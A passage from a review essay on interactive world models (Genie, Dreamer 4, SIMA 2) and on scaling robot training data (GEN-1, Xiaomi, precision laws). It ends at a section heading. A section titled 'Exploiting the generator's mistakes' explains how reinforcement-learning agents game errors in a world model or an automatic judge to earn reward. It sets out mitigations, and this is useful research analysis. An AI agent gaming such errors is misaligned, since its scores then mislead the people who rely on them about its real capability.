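One experiment did use the inferred actions to train an agent on CoinRun, a platform game that Genie had almost certainly never encountered. The researchers labelled videos of expert play with Genie's codes and trained an agent to predict the expert's next code. They then used recordings with real button presses to translate the codes into buttons. With only 200 of these samples, the agent matched one trained on the expert's real actions throughout. This is good evidence that agents can learn controls from unlabelled video, but this agent learned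 by imitation and never practised in a generated world.

The first Genie was also too limited for agents to practice in. Its memory covered only 16 frames, or 1.6 seconds of video, it generated about one frame a second, and it sometimes produced unrealistic futures.

### Genie 3 and Genie 4

Later versions are much faster and last longer:

| Version | Announced | Speed | Length of a session |
|---|---|---|---|
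| Genie | February 2024 | about 1 frame a second | 16 frames of memory |
| Genie 2 | 2024 | – | 10 to 20 seconds |
| Genie 3 | August 2025 | 24 frames a second | a few minutes |
| Genie 4 | October 2026 | real time | one to two minutes |

The Tech Portal's *Google newly released Genie 3 can create virtual environments from text prompts* (2025) quotes Shlomi Fruchter, a research director at DeepMind, calling Genie 3 "the first real-time interactive general-purpose world model". A user types a description, walks around the resulting scene and can type again to change the weather or add animals. According to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind's Genie 3 creates interactive 3D worlds that stay consistent*, the model generates each new frame using up to a minute of what came before, so a tree is still there when the user looks back. Agents could take only a narrow range of actions, and scenes with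 several independent characters were unreliable.

Google previewed Genie 4 on 27 October 2026 and released it to subscribers of its most expensive plan on 18 November. It adds sound and speech and improves the movement of people, air and colliding objects. The Indian Express' *What is Genie 4, Google’s new world model that can simulate humans* says a scene stays consistent for up to two minutes, while the Japanese outlet Mynavi News cites Google's model page for about one minute of continuous use. The model may be able to keep a scene consistent for two minutes while the service limits sessions to about one. Google simultaneously extended Genie 3 sessions from one minute to three, so the older model now allows longer ones.

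Google acknowledges that objects can change position or appearance during long sessions or after complicated edits. Complex physical interactions, legible text and accurate speech also remain unsolved, and camera controls lag.

In an experiment with the Gemini Robotics team, the language model Gemini 4 Argon broke a task into steps and passed them to Genie 4 as text while the video was running. The demonstration showed Apollo, a humanoid robot made by Apptronik, playing checkers. The Free Press Journal's *Google DeepMind Unveils Genie 4 For Real-Time AI Worlds With Built-In Audio* describes the aim as rehearsing robot scenarios before trying them in reality. But written steps are much coarser than the joint commands a robot needs, and a convincing video of Apollo playing checkers is not evidence that the robot can play.

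### Claims about scale from World Labs and MBZUAI

Other developers make broader claims about scaling than Google does. World Labs' *Atlas* (2026) introduces a model trained from scratch on text, images, video and three-dimensional data. From a few photographs, the model can reconstruct a place and produce up to a minute of video along a camera path the user chooses. World Labs says Atlas improves with more training compute and expects the trend to continue. The company made that measurement itself, and its statement alone doesn't show how fast returns diminish. Atlas's main strength is moving a camera through a scene, and an agent needs more than that for practice.

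PAN 2, from Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI) in Abu Dhabi, takes a scene and a written action and produces a video of the result. Like a JEPA, it first predicts the change in a compressed representation, but it then turns the prediction into pictures so that people can compare it with reality. The Emirati state news agency, WAM (2026), reports the university's claim of advanced results on six aspects of physical intelligence, including physical consistency and causal coherence, but gives no scores, model size or amount of training data. The university has released the model's weights and code, so outsiders can check the claim.

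### Dreamer 4 and practice in an imagined Minecraft

The most detailed evidence that an agent can learn from generated experience comes from a model of a single game. In Minecraft, players gather materials to make better tools, and experienced players take about 20 minutes to find a diamond. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) introduced Dreamer 3, the first program to collect diamonds from scratch without human data, but it had to play the real game for 100 million steps. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) tested its successor, Dreamer 4, under a harder condition, in which it could learn only from 2,541 hours of recorded human play, without playing the real game until the test.

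Training has three phases. In the first, a 2-billion-parameter model learns to predict the next frames of the recordings from the player's mouse and keyboard actions. In the second, Hafner and colleagues add outputs that predict which action the human took and whether it earned a reward, such as for mining iron. In the third, the agent starts from a moment in a recording and chooses actions, the model generates what follows, and the reward output scores the result. This phase improves the agent's choices while the transformer that generates the world stays frozen.

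To judge those choices, the program calculates a return for each step:

R(t) = r(t) + γ[(1 − λ)·v(t) + λ·R(t+1)]

Here r(t) is the predicted reward and v(t) is the agent's estimate of the rewards still to come. The number λ sets how much weight to give that estimate relative to the rest of the imagined sequence, and γ = 0.997 makes distant rewards count for less. Training makes an action more likely if the return is higher than the estimate and less likely if it is lower.

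With this value of γ, a reward about 230 steps away, or 12 seconds of play, counts half as much as an immediate one. A diamond 24,000 steps away would count for almost nothing. Hafner and colleagues therefore trained the agent on 20 shorter tasks and, during the test, prompted it to do them in a fixed order that they had chosen.

In testing, every agent played 1,000 hour-long episodes of the real game, starting each one with nothing in a new random world. The table shows how often four agents reached each milestone.

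| Milestone | Imitation from scratch | Imitation, starting from Gemma 3 | Imitation, starting from the world model | Dreamer 4, with imagined practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stone pickaxe | 53.8% | 76.7% | 89.4% | 90.1% |
| Iron ore | 26.5% | 46.3% | 62.9% | 66.7% |
| Iron ingot | 4.3% | 22.5% | 27.8% | 39.5% |
| Iron pickaxe | 0.6% | 11.2% | 16.9% | 29.0% |
| Diamond | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.7% |

The last two columns isolate the effect of practice. It added almost nothing for the stone pickaxe, which the agent could already make, but raised the success rate for the iron pickaxe from 16.9% to 29.0%. After practice, the agent got a diamond in 0.7% of episodes. Learning to predict the game's video helped more than practice did, raising the iron pickaxe rate from 0.6% to 16.9%. It was also a better starting point than Gemma 3, which Google had pretrained on far more data.

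The model needed surprisingly few action labels. Hafner and colleagues trained it on all the video but gave it the actions for only part. With 100 hours of actions, the model got 85% of the benefit of full labelling on one measure of picture accuracy and all of it on another. If this holds outside Minecraft, developers could train models on very large amounts of ordinary video and record actions for only a small fraction.

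In this case, generating experience takes little enough compute to scale. The model runs at 21 frames a second on one Nvidia H100 chip, slightly faster than the game. OpenAI's earlier Minecraft agent, VPT, practised for 194,000 hours in the real game before it could obtain diamonds. Generating that much play at this speed would take one chip about 21 years, or a thousand chips about eight days.

### SIMA 2 in Genie's worlds

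Dreamer 4 practises in a copy of one game, whereas Genie can produce almost any scene. *SIMA 2* (Google DeepMind's SIMA Team, 2025) tested whether an agent could use that variety. The agent, also called SIMA 2, is a small version of Google's Gemini model, further trained to play three-dimensional games through the screen, keyboard and mouse. It learned first from human play in ten games and research environments, then by reinforcement learning on tasks whose success a program could check. None of this training took place in Genie.

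The team first demonstrated, without reporting success rates, that SIMA 2 could walk to the places and objects they named in photorealistic scenes from Genie 3. They then let the agent improve by itself. One copy of Gemini proposed tasks, SIMA 2 attempted them, and another copy watched the video and scored each attempt from 0 to 100. SIMA 2 then trained on its scored attempts.

The team trained the agent in city scenes, with tasks such as finding a lollipop in a sweet shop, and held out natural scenes for testing, with tasks such as walking to a red mushroom. Scores rose on nearly all the training tasks, often by 25 points or more, and on most of the natural scenes, so the agent did not merely memorise the city scenes. But the tasks were mostly navigation, the same generator made the training and test worlds, and Gemini scored the agent during both training and testing.

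The same method worked in ASKA, a commercial game that SIMA 2 had not trained on. At first the agent succeeded on fewer than a quarter of a fixed set of tasks. After several rounds it passed all of them, and its average score exceeded that of experienced human players. An agent that practised on tasks proposed by Gemini built a shelter within an hour, getting much further than the original SIMA 2. But ASKA is an ordinary game with fixed rules, so this result is stronger evidence for automatic scoring than for generated worlds.

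### Tests outside the generator

An agent's scores inside a generated world may reflect quirks of the generator, so tests outside it matter more. Dreamer 4 passed such a test in the real Minecraft. In robotics, *World-Gymnast* (2026) trains robot controllers with reinforcement learning inside a learned world model and compares the results with training in SIMPLER, a conventional simulator. Its examples favour the learned model, and it judges the simulator-trained controller less suitable for real use. The researchers also trained controllers on new scenes without any expert recordings, and generators are supposed to provide this kind of extra experience.

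*WorldArena 2.0* (2026) turns this comparison into a standard benchmark of how useful different world models are for training. Each world model first adapts to recordings from a simulator. A robot controller is then trained inside the world model and tested in the original simulator. A good result shows only that the controller works in a simulator, and the benchmark evaluates transfer to physical robots separately.

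Carmakers have gone further in practice but published less evidence. TMTPost's *世界模型变天了*, a November 2026 survey of the field, reports that Tesla described using world models to test new driving software and train it by reinforcement learning. Baidu's Apollo World reportedly covers 100,000 virtual kilometres a day, about as much as one test car with a safety driver covers in three years. Only Baidu has provided evidence that Apollo World meets the company's own standards of accuracy.

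### Experience missing from the training video

A world model learns from recordings, so an agent practising inside it cannot learn facts about the world that are in neither the recordings nor the model's design. Self-play in chess avoids this problem because the rules are exact, so every new game is real chess. If a world model's recordings include no ice, it may wrongly predict how a robot slides, and an agent that practises there for a million hours will learn the same error.

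Hafner and colleagues used Minecraft to test whether Dreamer 4 could learn about new places from video without recorded actions. Minecraft has an ordinary landscape, the Overworld, and two stranger regions, the Nether and the End. When trained only on Overworld video, the model generated poor continuations of scenes from the Nether. After the researchers added video of the Nether and the End without any actions, the model applied controls learned in the Overworld to these regions and reached 76% to 80% of the benefit of full action labels.

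Supporters can reply that a generator can be useful without containing new facts, because practice helps agents make better use of old ones. Dreamer 4's recordings included people making iron pickaxes, yet an agent that imitated them succeeded much less often than one that also practised. Generators can also recombine familiar elements into many more situations than anyone has filmed. This argument is strong for making skills more reliable but weaker for situations far outside the recordings, where Kang and colleagues found that video models copy the nearest known example.

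### Exploiting the generator's mistakes

Reinforcement learning favors whatever earns a reward, including actions that exploit mistakes in the world model. Suppose an agent compares 100 plans that are all worth 0.30, and the model's estimates have random errors with a standard deviation of 0.10. The highest estimate will be about 0.55 on average, although that plan is no better than the rest. A longer search finds larger mistakes, so more practice can make an agent worse in reality while its scores in the model rise.

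Current world models still make many mistakes. When people tried 16 tasks inside models of Minecraft, they completed 14 in Dreamer 4's model but only five in Oasis, a large rival. After a player placed a few blocks, Oasis would add whole buildings that nobody had made. Dreamer 4's model uses only the last 9.6 seconds as context, and items in the player's inventory sometimes change. TMTPost reports on a November 2026 evaluation by the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence of 16 world models. The best scored 53.3, and the open models averaged 30.3, with weaknesses in physical laws and cause and effect.

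Hafner and colleagues penalised the agent during training for straying far from human behaviour, and started each imagined sequence from a real recorded moment so that errors had less time to build up. The agent learned to imitate recordings of completed tasks, but the part that predicts the world trained only on randomly chosen stretches of play, because a model trained on successes would generate success too readily. The researchers also gave this part no information about the current task. Otherwise it might learn that players looking for diamonds tend to find them, and produce diamonds whatever the agent did.

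These measures limit exploitation but also discovery, since an agent that stays close to human behaviour is unlikely to find a radically better strategy. *World Models as an Intermediary between Agents and the Real World* (2026) proposes that agents practise mostly in the model and occasionally act in reality to collect new data and check what they have learned. Hafner and colleagues likewise suggest adding small amounts of corrective experience from the real environment. Agents would then have plenty of experience, but not an unlimited amount, because they would need more real checks as they explored further.

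### Rewards in a world made of pixels

Reinforcement learning on mathematics scaled well partly because a program could check each answer. In a conventional game, a program can likewise look up whether the player is holding a particular object. Genie produces only frames, with no separate record of what is in the scene, so a person or a program has to judge from the images whether the agent succeeded.

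Having Gemini score SIMA 2's attempts solves this problem but introduces errors. Suppose an agent succeeds on 10% of its attempts, and the judge passes every success and 5% of the failures. Of every 1,000 attempts, the judge passes 100 successes and 45 failures, so nearly a third of the rewarded attempts are failures. This share is highest on hard tasks, where successes are rare. The SIMA Team adjusted the scoring instructions to match human preferences on a small set of recordings, but training may lead the agent to behave in ways that set did not cover. Dreamer 4 learned its rewards from the game's event logs, which are rarely available for internet video.

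*AgentGarten* (2026) keeps the rules of its worlds in ordinary software. A simulator or game engine tracks the objects and applies the rules, and a neural network only turns the result into realistic pictures. Objects are therefore not lost when the player looks away, and a program can check whether a task is complete. New worlds are written as code, so developers can add many of them. The drawback is that a person or program has to write the rules, and avoiding that work was one of the main reasons for learning worlds from video.

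AgentGarten's agents learned in four rounds what took a conventional reinforcement-learning agent millions. They learned by writing playbooks for later agents, so the comparison does not measure how much the realistic pictures helped.

### Language, mathematics and coding

SIMA 2 is the only agent in this group that its developers tested on general cognitive tasks, and its scores fell. The SIMA Team compared it with the same Gemini model before game training. The figures below are relative changes from that baseline, first after the agent learned from recorded play and again after reinforcement learning in games.

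| Test | After recorded play | After reinforcement learning as well |
|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | −4.0% | −8.4% |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | −25.5% | −15.4% |
| GPQA Diamond (advanced science questions) | −16.3% | −19.5% |

If the original model had solved 60% of the AIME problems, for example, it would have solved about 45% after the first stage and 51% after the second. The SIMA Team calls the losses minor, which is fair for programming but understates the drop in mathematics. The team ran the test to detect forgetting, a common result of specialised training that it had tried to prevent by mixing ordinary Gemini training data into the game data. A fairer test of transfer would compare the model with a copy given the same amount of unrelated training. The table covers only training in games, not the later practice in Genie, but it shows no sign that acting in three-dimensional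 worlds improves reasoning.

SIMA 2 could complete some tasks in Minecraft, a game it had never played, and the team credits much of this to Gemini's general knowledge. But that knowledge was not enough by itself, since Gemini models without the game training succeeded on only 3.2% to 7.0% of the team's tasks.

Dreamer 4 cannot take a language test, because it receives each task as a number and produces only mouse and keyboard actions. The closest thing to a positive result comes from worlds without pictures. *PhantomEnvironments* (2026) trains language models to search for information in fictional worlds that a program writes from templates, so the program can supply every correct answer. This training made the models better at searching for real information, mainly through questions that require following a chain of facts. Training on comparison questions helped specifically with real comparison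 questions.

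## Training robots on their own recorded actions

An agent trained in a generated world also learns the generator's mistakes about friction, weight and contact. Recordings of real movement don't contain these mistakes, and if they include the robot's commands, they show what each command caused, which ordinary video does not. Robot developers have long trained controllers on such recordings. A few companies now have more than 100,000 hours of them, enough to test whether robots improve with more data as predictably as language models did.

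### Learning by imitation

In teleoperation, a person steers a robot by hand, often by moving a matching arm, while a computer stores the camera images and the movements. A neural network then learns to copy the operator. Researchers call this behaviour cloning. Training maximises the average, over all the recorded moments, of

log π(a | o, l)

Here o is what the robot observes (its camera images and joint positions), l is the written instruction, a is the operator's movement over roughly the next second, and π is the probability the controller gives to that movement. The operator's movement is the training target, as the actual next word is in language pretraining.

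Often several movements would be right. If half the operators steer left around a vase and half steer right, a controller trained to minimize its average error would steer straight into it. Many developers therefore generate movements much as diffusion models generate video. The controller starts from random numbers and refines them in a few steps into one of the movements an operator might have made.

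Small errors also accumulate. After a slip, the robot is in a position that no operator recorded, so its next guess is worse. *Physical AI* sets out the mathematics, which Ross and Bagnell worked out in 2010. If the controller errs with probability ε at each step and loses one point for each step spent off course, one mistake can spoil all the remaining steps, so the expected loss over a task of T steps can grow as T²ε. With an error rate of one in a thousand, a 100-step task can lose about 10 points, and a 1,000-step task can fail altogether. If people also supply the right action for situations the robot gets into, the loss grows only as Tε, multiplied by a factor for how hard mistakes are to undo. A recording of a recovery can therefore be more useful than another clean demonstration. People find it hard to say what a robot should have done when they were not steering it, so some teams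 let the controller run and have an operator take over when it goes wrong.

A vision-language-action model (VLA) starts from a network already trained on web images and text, so the robot does not need its own recordings to learn what a teapot looks like. One of Xiaomi's robot models combines a vision-language model of 4.4 billion parameters, which processes the camera images and the instruction, with a network of 0.6 billion parameters that produces the movements. In *Mind to Hand* (2025), the robot maker Astribot instead groups common arm movements into a small library during the main stage of training and gives each group its own token, so a language model can predict movements the way it predicts words. Astribot tested this VLA, Lumo-1, on instructions that its robot recordings did not contain, such as moving "the animal that eats bamboo" into a box. The model can learn the movement from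 the recordings, but it has to learn what pandas eat from text and images.

### The data gap and the cost of an hour

*Physical AI* cites an estimate by Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, that the largest teleoperation datasets amount to about one year of robot experience. A person would need about 100,000 years to read and view the text and images used to train vision-language models.

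| Method | Equipment | Speed | What the recordings lack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teleoperation | about $20,000 for a complete two-armed system | the baseline | a good sense of touch for the operator |
| Handheld gripper | a few hundred dollars | over 3 times faster on one task | the arm's joint movements, and usually forces |
| Wearable exoskeleton | about $600 | 5.7 seconds a task instead of 17.3 | detailed force feedback |
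| Simulator | computers | 780,000 recordings in 11 hours, equal to about 6,500 hours of demonstration | accurate contact and friction |

The equipment is now cheap, so most of the cost of teleoperation is labour. As an illustration, if an operator costs $25 an hour, a $20,000 robot lasts 4,000 hours, and half of each session is spent putting objects back in place, an hour of usable recording costs $60. If Goldberg's 100,000 years are counted as 24-hour days, matching them would take 876 million hours and about $53 billion. That is only seven or eight times what willdepue estimates laboratories now spend on outside data in a year.

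Unlike web text, robot recordings cost more to collect when they have to be varied, and they lose value whenever the robot's design changes. *Pathways to Data Scaling Law of Robotics Foundation Model*, a robotics researcher's blog post, gives the example of a company with a thousand robots folding cloth at tables. If next month the company needs recordings of robots pushing wheelchairs outdoors, it has to build most of the operation again. Manufacturers also change their robots' designs often while they are still looking for the right one.

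Handheld grippers and similar devices avoid much of this cost because they need no robot. A person uses the gripper to pick things up in a kitchen or a shop while sensors record how it moves. Three people using one such device, the Universal Manipulation Interface (UMI), collected 1,400 demonstrations in 30 locations in 12 person-hours. The largest datasets now come from devices of this kind, so most of their "robot data" are recordings of human movement that a robot's gripper can copy.

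Simulators are cheaper still, and training on simulated data has worked better than many people expected for tasks where the outcome depends mainly on shape and position. One model trained only on 630,000 simulated recordings matched a model of the same design trained largely on real ones. In a controlled study of robots pushing objects, adding simulated data raised success two- to sevenfold when real recordings were scarce, but the gains levelled off unless the number of real recordings also grew.

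### Variety matters more than volume

Early evidence for scaling in robotics came from a meta-analysis of 327 papers, which Sartor and Thompson first posted in 2024. In general, robots did better with more data, larger models and more compute, along power-law curves, and the gains were steeper than those on language tasks. This finding made scaling in robotics plausible, but it averages over very different tasks and measures, so a company cannot use it to predict how much another 10,000 hours of data would improve its robots.

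Lin and colleagues, also in 2024, used handheld grippers to collect demonstrations of single tasks. They trained controllers on different mixtures of this data, varying one factor at a time, and tested them on real robots in new places with new objects. Success rose roughly as a power law with the number of places and objects in the training data, but extra demonstrations in the same place stopped helping beyond a threshold. Guided by this result, four people collected enough data in one afternoon to train controllers for two tasks, and these controllers succeeded about 90% of the time in unfamiliar places.

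The number of hours in a robot dataset is a poor measure of its usefulness unless it is reported with the number of places, objects and tasks. Five hundred demonstrations in one kitchen may be less useful than ten in each of 50 kitchens. Extra hours in the same room cost the least to record but are also the least useful.

### GEN-0 and GEN-1

In November 2025, Generalist AI announced GEN-0, a robot model trained on over 270,000 hours of recorded movement from thousands of homes, warehouses and workplaces. *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* presents a scaling law for the model. The company pretrained models on different amounts of data, trained each further on tasks such as handling clothes, and measured how well it predicted the next recorded movement. The prediction error fell as a power law in the number of pretraining recordings. Generalist AI uses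 the fitted curves to estimate how much more data a customer's task would need, as language-model developers do with theirs.

Models with roughly a billion parameters stopped improving as the data grew, while those with 7 billion or more kept improving. The newsletter article *Training power laws translate to robotics* describes the small models as having "ossified", meaning they could not absorb new information. If this is right, a laboratory that tests only small models could wrongly conclude that more robot data would not help.

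The company reported these results in a blog post that no outside reviewers have checked. The law describes prediction error on the company's own tasks, and a reader cannot convert that error into the share of boxes a robot would fold correctly. Within five months of the post, Generalist AI had nearly doubled its dataset and expected more physical experience to bring further gains, although one heading in the post reads "Robotics is No Longer Limited By Data".

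The successor, GEN-1, appeared in April 2026. Generalist AI says in *GEN-1* that it trained the model from scratch on half a million hours of recordings, whereas most VLAs start from a ready-made vision-language model. People wearing pincers called "data hands" supplied the recordings, according to the press report *From folding boxes to fixing vacuums, GEN-1 robotics model hits 99% reliability*. Hernández Dalas (2026) reports in *Generalist introduces GEN-1 general-purpose model for physical AI* that the company claims GEN-1 has an average success rate of 99% on tasks where earlier models reached 64%, works about three times as fast as current methods, and needs only one hour of robot data for each result.

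If outsiders confirm these figures, they matter commercially, because a robot that fails once in a hundred attempts can do paid work, while one that fails once in three usually cannot. They are weaker evidence about scaling, because GEN-1 differs from its predecessors in design as well as data, so nobody outside the company can tell how much the extra hours of data contributed. Generalist AI acknowledges that the model "does not solve all tasks".

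### Xiaomi's test of data and model size

The electronics maker Xiaomi ran a more informative public experiment, because it tested the effect of pretraining data on real robots. *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026) describes a VLA trained on over 100,000 hours of UMI recordings from homes, shops, offices, factories and outdoor places. Labelling these by hand would have been too slow, so Xiaomi had a vision-language model describe what changed in each short clip, which took about two weeks for the whole collection. The VLA then learned to produce the movements that bring about a described change. In a second stage, Xiaomi trained it on about 10,000 hours of more carefully labelled recordings, including over 7,200 hours from the company's own robots, to adapt it to robot bodies and ordinary instructions.

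To save compute, Xiaomi ran its scaling tests on about 20,000 hours of the UMI data. It pretrained a 5.1-billion-parameter model on an eighth, a quarter, a half and all of those hours, and trained models of 2.6 billion and 10.5 billion parameters on all of them. Error on held-out recordings fell with each increase in data. With the two smaller amounts, the error fell at first during training and then rose, a sign that the model had begun to memorise its training examples. Larger models also had lower error, but model size made less difference than the amount of data.

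Xiaomi gave every version the same second stage, then tested them on storing shoes, packing a bag, organising a table and tidying a sofa. The models had trained on these tasks, but not in these rooms or with these objects.

| Pretraining data | Model size (parameters) | Success on real robots |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.1 billion | 26% |
| 2,500 hours | 5.1 billion | 53% |
| 10,000 hours | 5.1 billion | 69% |
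| 20,000 hours | 5.1 billion | 75% |
| 20,000 hours | 2.6 billion | 61% |
| 20,000 hours | 10.5 billion | 79% |

Each drop in pretraining error came with a higher success rate. Xiaomi did not fit a formula to its results, but they suggest about 19% fewer failures for each doubling of the data. The failure rate fell from 47% with 2,500 hours to 31% with 10,000 and 25% with 20,000. If that trend held, halving the failure rate would take about ten times the data, and the full 100,000 hours would bring success to about 85%. The trend rests on only three points, however, and a few lucky attempts could change its slope considerably, because the shoe-storage success rates for the three model sizes (58%, 75% and 92%) match 7, 9 and 11 successes in 12 attempts.

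The table also shows why error on recordings can mislead. A fourfold increase in parameters raised success by 18 points, nearly as much as the 22 points from an eightfold increase in data. But error differed only modestly between the model sizes, and Xiaomi concluded that data was the main bottleneck. Xiaomi's small model may also have been far from its limit, since Generalist AI's small models stalled on a much larger dataset.

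### The price of accuracy

Factories often need a robot to do one familiar job with very small tolerances, so precision matters more than the ability to work in a new room. In *The Curse of Precision*, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied how many demonstrations that precision requires. They simulated a Franka arm pushing a square peg into a square hole and varied the clearance from 10 millimetres down to 4. At each clearance, they trained controllers on different numbers of demonstrations and counted successes.

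At a fixed clearance, failures fell as a power law in the number of demonstrations, but the exponent shrank as the fit became tighter. Halving the failures takes about 2.6 times the data at 10 millimetres and about 38 times at 4 millimetres. From these curves Xu and colleagues estimated how many demonstrations, N, a given success rate requires at each tolerance, P, and found

log N = m / (P − c) + n

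Here m and n depend on the task and the target success rate, and c is the finest tolerance the whole system can reach. As P approaches c, the fraction grows without limit, and N grows faster than exponentially. For the peg, c is 2.35 millimetres. The figures below use the fitted values and base-2 logarithms, because that base makes the paper's two sets of fits agree.

| Clearance | Demonstrations for 50% success | Demonstrations for 90% success |
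|---|---|---|
| 10 mm | about 430 | about 2,300 |
| 7 mm | about 710 | about 12,000 |
| 5 mm | about 1,900 | about 300,000 |
| 4 mm | about 7,300 | about 29 million |

Xu and colleagues give 200 to 2,000 demonstrations as examples of the training sizes they used, so the largest numbers are extrapolations that show how steep the curve is rather than a realistic amount of data to collect. Each point comes from a single training run, and its success rate is the average of the three best checks during that run. Still, the pattern held for stacking thin blocks and for rolling a ball into a target.

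Improving the equipment moved the limit, c, much further than more data would have. Without a camera on the robot's wrist, c rose to 3.85 millimetres, so on this formula no number of demonstrations would make the robot reliable at a clearance of 3 millimetres. The choice of expert also mattered. The original scripted expert made two small corrections at the mouth of the hole and succeeded about 98% of the time at 5 millimetres, while a bolder expert pushed straight in and succeeded about half the time. Yet training on only the bolder expert's successes lowered c to 1.27 millimetres, probably because the original expert's corrections had paired similar-looking scenes with different movements.

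The law may also fail to appear if the network is too small. On the ball task, it fit the relationship between data and success very poorly (R² of 0.22, where 1 is perfect) until the team enlarged the network, after which the fit was almost exact (0.99). This resembles the stalled small models that Generalist AI reports. For a skill that needs accuracy, a flat curve may mean that the network is too small or that the robot cannot see well enough, and recording more hours would fix neither problem. All the experiments were simulated, so the same formula may not hold for real pegs, which bend, wear and stick.

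### Where the comparison with text breaks down

The usual calculation of how to divide compute between model and data assumes that every token is equally informative. Robot recordings are far from that, because many are near-repeats. Astribot used a formula for repeated data, which other researchers had developed for language models, to predict the error of its own robot model:

D′ = U + U·R*·(1 − e^(−R/R*))

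U is the amount of unique data, R is the number of times training repeats it, R* is a constant that sets how fast repetition loses value, and D′ is the amount of fresh data that would have the same effect. If R* were 4, for example, 1,000 hours repeated ten times would count as about 4,700 hours, and more repetition could never raise that above 5,000. The predictions in *Mind to Hand* closely matched the measured errors. Astribot also varied the lighting and viewpoints in the images, which improved performance on tests with similar changes. It discarded recordings that followed nearly the same path through space as others for the same instruction.

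Language developers can also treat a lower loss as a rough sign of a better model, but this is unsafe for robot controllers. Xu and colleagues stopped using error as their measure because it did not reliably track success. An average counts a centimetre of error equally whether the arm is crossing empty space, where it does no harm, or reaching the rim of a cup, where it makes the grasp fail. Xiaomi's results show that error and success can move together when the training recipe stays fixed, but they don't justify comparing different recipes on error alone.

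Success rates avoid this problem but are slow to measure. Researchers can test a language model on thousands of questions in an afternoon, but someone has to reset the table after every robot attempt. A robot that succeeds in 30 of 40 attempts probably has a true success rate between about 60% and 86%, so an exponent fitted to a few such points could be far off.

Robot recordings also take time to produce. Nie, Liu and Wang (2026) point out in *Teach and Grow* that a record of a robot's action and its consequence does not exist until a robot or a simulator runs. A thousand robots working eight hours a day, with half of that time yielding usable recordings, would need 250 days to produce a million usable hours.

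That obstacle is smaller for driving, because cars on the road produce recordings as a by-product. Using 500,000 hours of driving, Baniodeh and colleagues found that both the loss and the planner's performance in simulated traffic improved as compute grew. The most efficient model size grew 1.5 times as fast as the dataset. This is one of the few measurements of the best split between parameters and data for a physical task. A robot doing useful work in a warehouse could collect data in the same way, but it would first have to be good enough to work there.

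### New tasks, places and bodies

Working in a new room is easier for a robot than doing a new job, and the results reflect this. Lin's controllers and Xiaomi's models both worked in unfamiliar places, as did π0.5, the imitation-trained controller that RoboJEPA's developers used for comparison. Only 2.4% of the examples in the first phase of π0.5's training came from mobile robots in homes, with the rest coming from sources such as other robots and web data, yet it could control mobile robots in homes it had never entered.

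New tasks usually need some new data. In blind trials, Toyota Research Institute compared broadly pretrained controllers with controllers trained on a single task. The pretrained ones needed a third to a fifth as much data for the new task, but without further training their results were mixed. Xiaomi taught its model four new tasks (packing a phone, loading laundry, refilling a printer and packing a box) with 36 hours of recordings. Over ten attempts at each task, the model succeeded 75% of the time, compared with 40% for π0.5 trained on the same recordings. On refilling the printer, it succeeded 70% of the time, compared with 20% for the better of two rival models.

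Models do worse when tested without further demonstrations. RoboCasa365, a simulated kitchen benchmark, includes combinations of steps that never appear in the training demonstrations. Xiaomi's model completed 80.2% of the single-step tasks, 57.1% of the longer tasks it had trained on and 32.1% of the new combinations. The next best model completed 14.9% of the new combinations, so this is a real advance, but a robot that fails two-thirds of the time would not be useful in a kitchen. On RoboDojo, another simulated benchmark, Xiaomi's model had the best average score but completed only 13.9% of attempts overall and 3.6% of those with open-ended instructions.

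The evidence on whether a controller can work in new bodies comes mainly from walking. Ai et al., in *Towards Embodiment Scaling Laws in Robot Locomotion*, used a program to generate about 1,000 simulated robots with two, four or six legs. They trained a separate expert for each robot by reinforcement learning, then trained one controller to imitate all the experts. Training on more bodies made the controller better at walking in new ones, and it worked on two real robots without any adjustment. Adding bodies helped more than adding data for the same bodies, which is similar to Lin's result about rooms. Walking may be an easy case because the ground is much the same for every robot. Generalist AI says that GEN-1 now works with a broad range of robot hands.

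### Effects beyond robotics

Vision-language-action models (VLAs) are the best place to look for wider benefits because they can still answer questions in words after learning to control a robot. Astribot tested its VLA, Lumo-1, on seven sets of questions about images and space, first after extra training on images and text, then after a further 200 billion tokens of training, mostly on robot recordings.

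| Test (score out of 100) | Before robot training | After robot training |
|---|---|---|
| CV-Bench | 86.4 | 84.9 |
| EmbSpatial | 75.6 | 71.7 |
| Where2Place | 69.1 | 64.1 |
| RoboSpatial | 62.6 | 56.6 |
| BLINK | 82.4 | 80.9 |
| RefSpatial-Bench | 51.0 | 50.8 |
| SAT | 74.7 | 69.3 |

All seven scores fell, by about three points on average. Astribot reasonably takes this as evidence that the model largely kept its abilities. But experience of moving objects should help most with spatial questions, if it helps with language tasks at all. The drop may come from dilution, because only 5.8% of the tokens in this stage were ordinary images and text. As with SIMA 2, there was no copy trained on unrelated material for comparison. The model also got worse at following abstract instructions after this stage, but improved again once Astribot trained it to reason in words before acting.

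Xiaomi mixed one part of ordinary image-and-text data into every ten parts of training data to preserve what its model already knew, and tested the model only on robot tasks. Astribot's questions do not cover mathematics, programming or abstract puzzles. These developers treat general knowledge as something robot training might damage, and they have not looked for improvements in it.

Recent results show much more clearly that abilities learned from language can transfer to robots. Nie and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a set of robot tools for finding objects, planning paths and controlling contact. After seeing a few successful demonstrations, the system wrote its own reusable procedures and completed 99.9% of the tasks in LIBERO, a simulated benchmark, and 92.4% in a version with altered conditions, with no change to the model's weights. It could complete some tasks without demonstrations,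 but too unreliably to keep the procedures. The tools did much of the physical work and LIBERO is a forgiving test, but the model decided what to do next without ever having been trained as a robot controller.

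## Human video as a substitute for robot data

Robot recordings are expensive because someone has to steer a robot or carry a special gripper to make each one. People handle objects all day without either, and a head-worn camera films their hands from roughly where a humanoid robot's camera would be. Researchers call this egocentric video. Jang (2026), in *World Models and the Data Problem in Robotics*, argues that it is the only source large enough for general-purpose robots, since 8 billion people each accumulate about 16 waking hours of experience a day. Jang, an NVIDIA researcher writing in his own name, imagines a model trained on 100 million hours, which he equates to roughly 150 lifetimes of 76 years. His calculation includes sleep, and counting only waking hours gives about 225 lifetimes.

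Human video is hard to use in place of robot data because it contains no motor commands for a controller to copy. A video of someone pouring tea shows only the resulting motion, and the hand in it has joints that the robot may lack.

### Getting actions out of video

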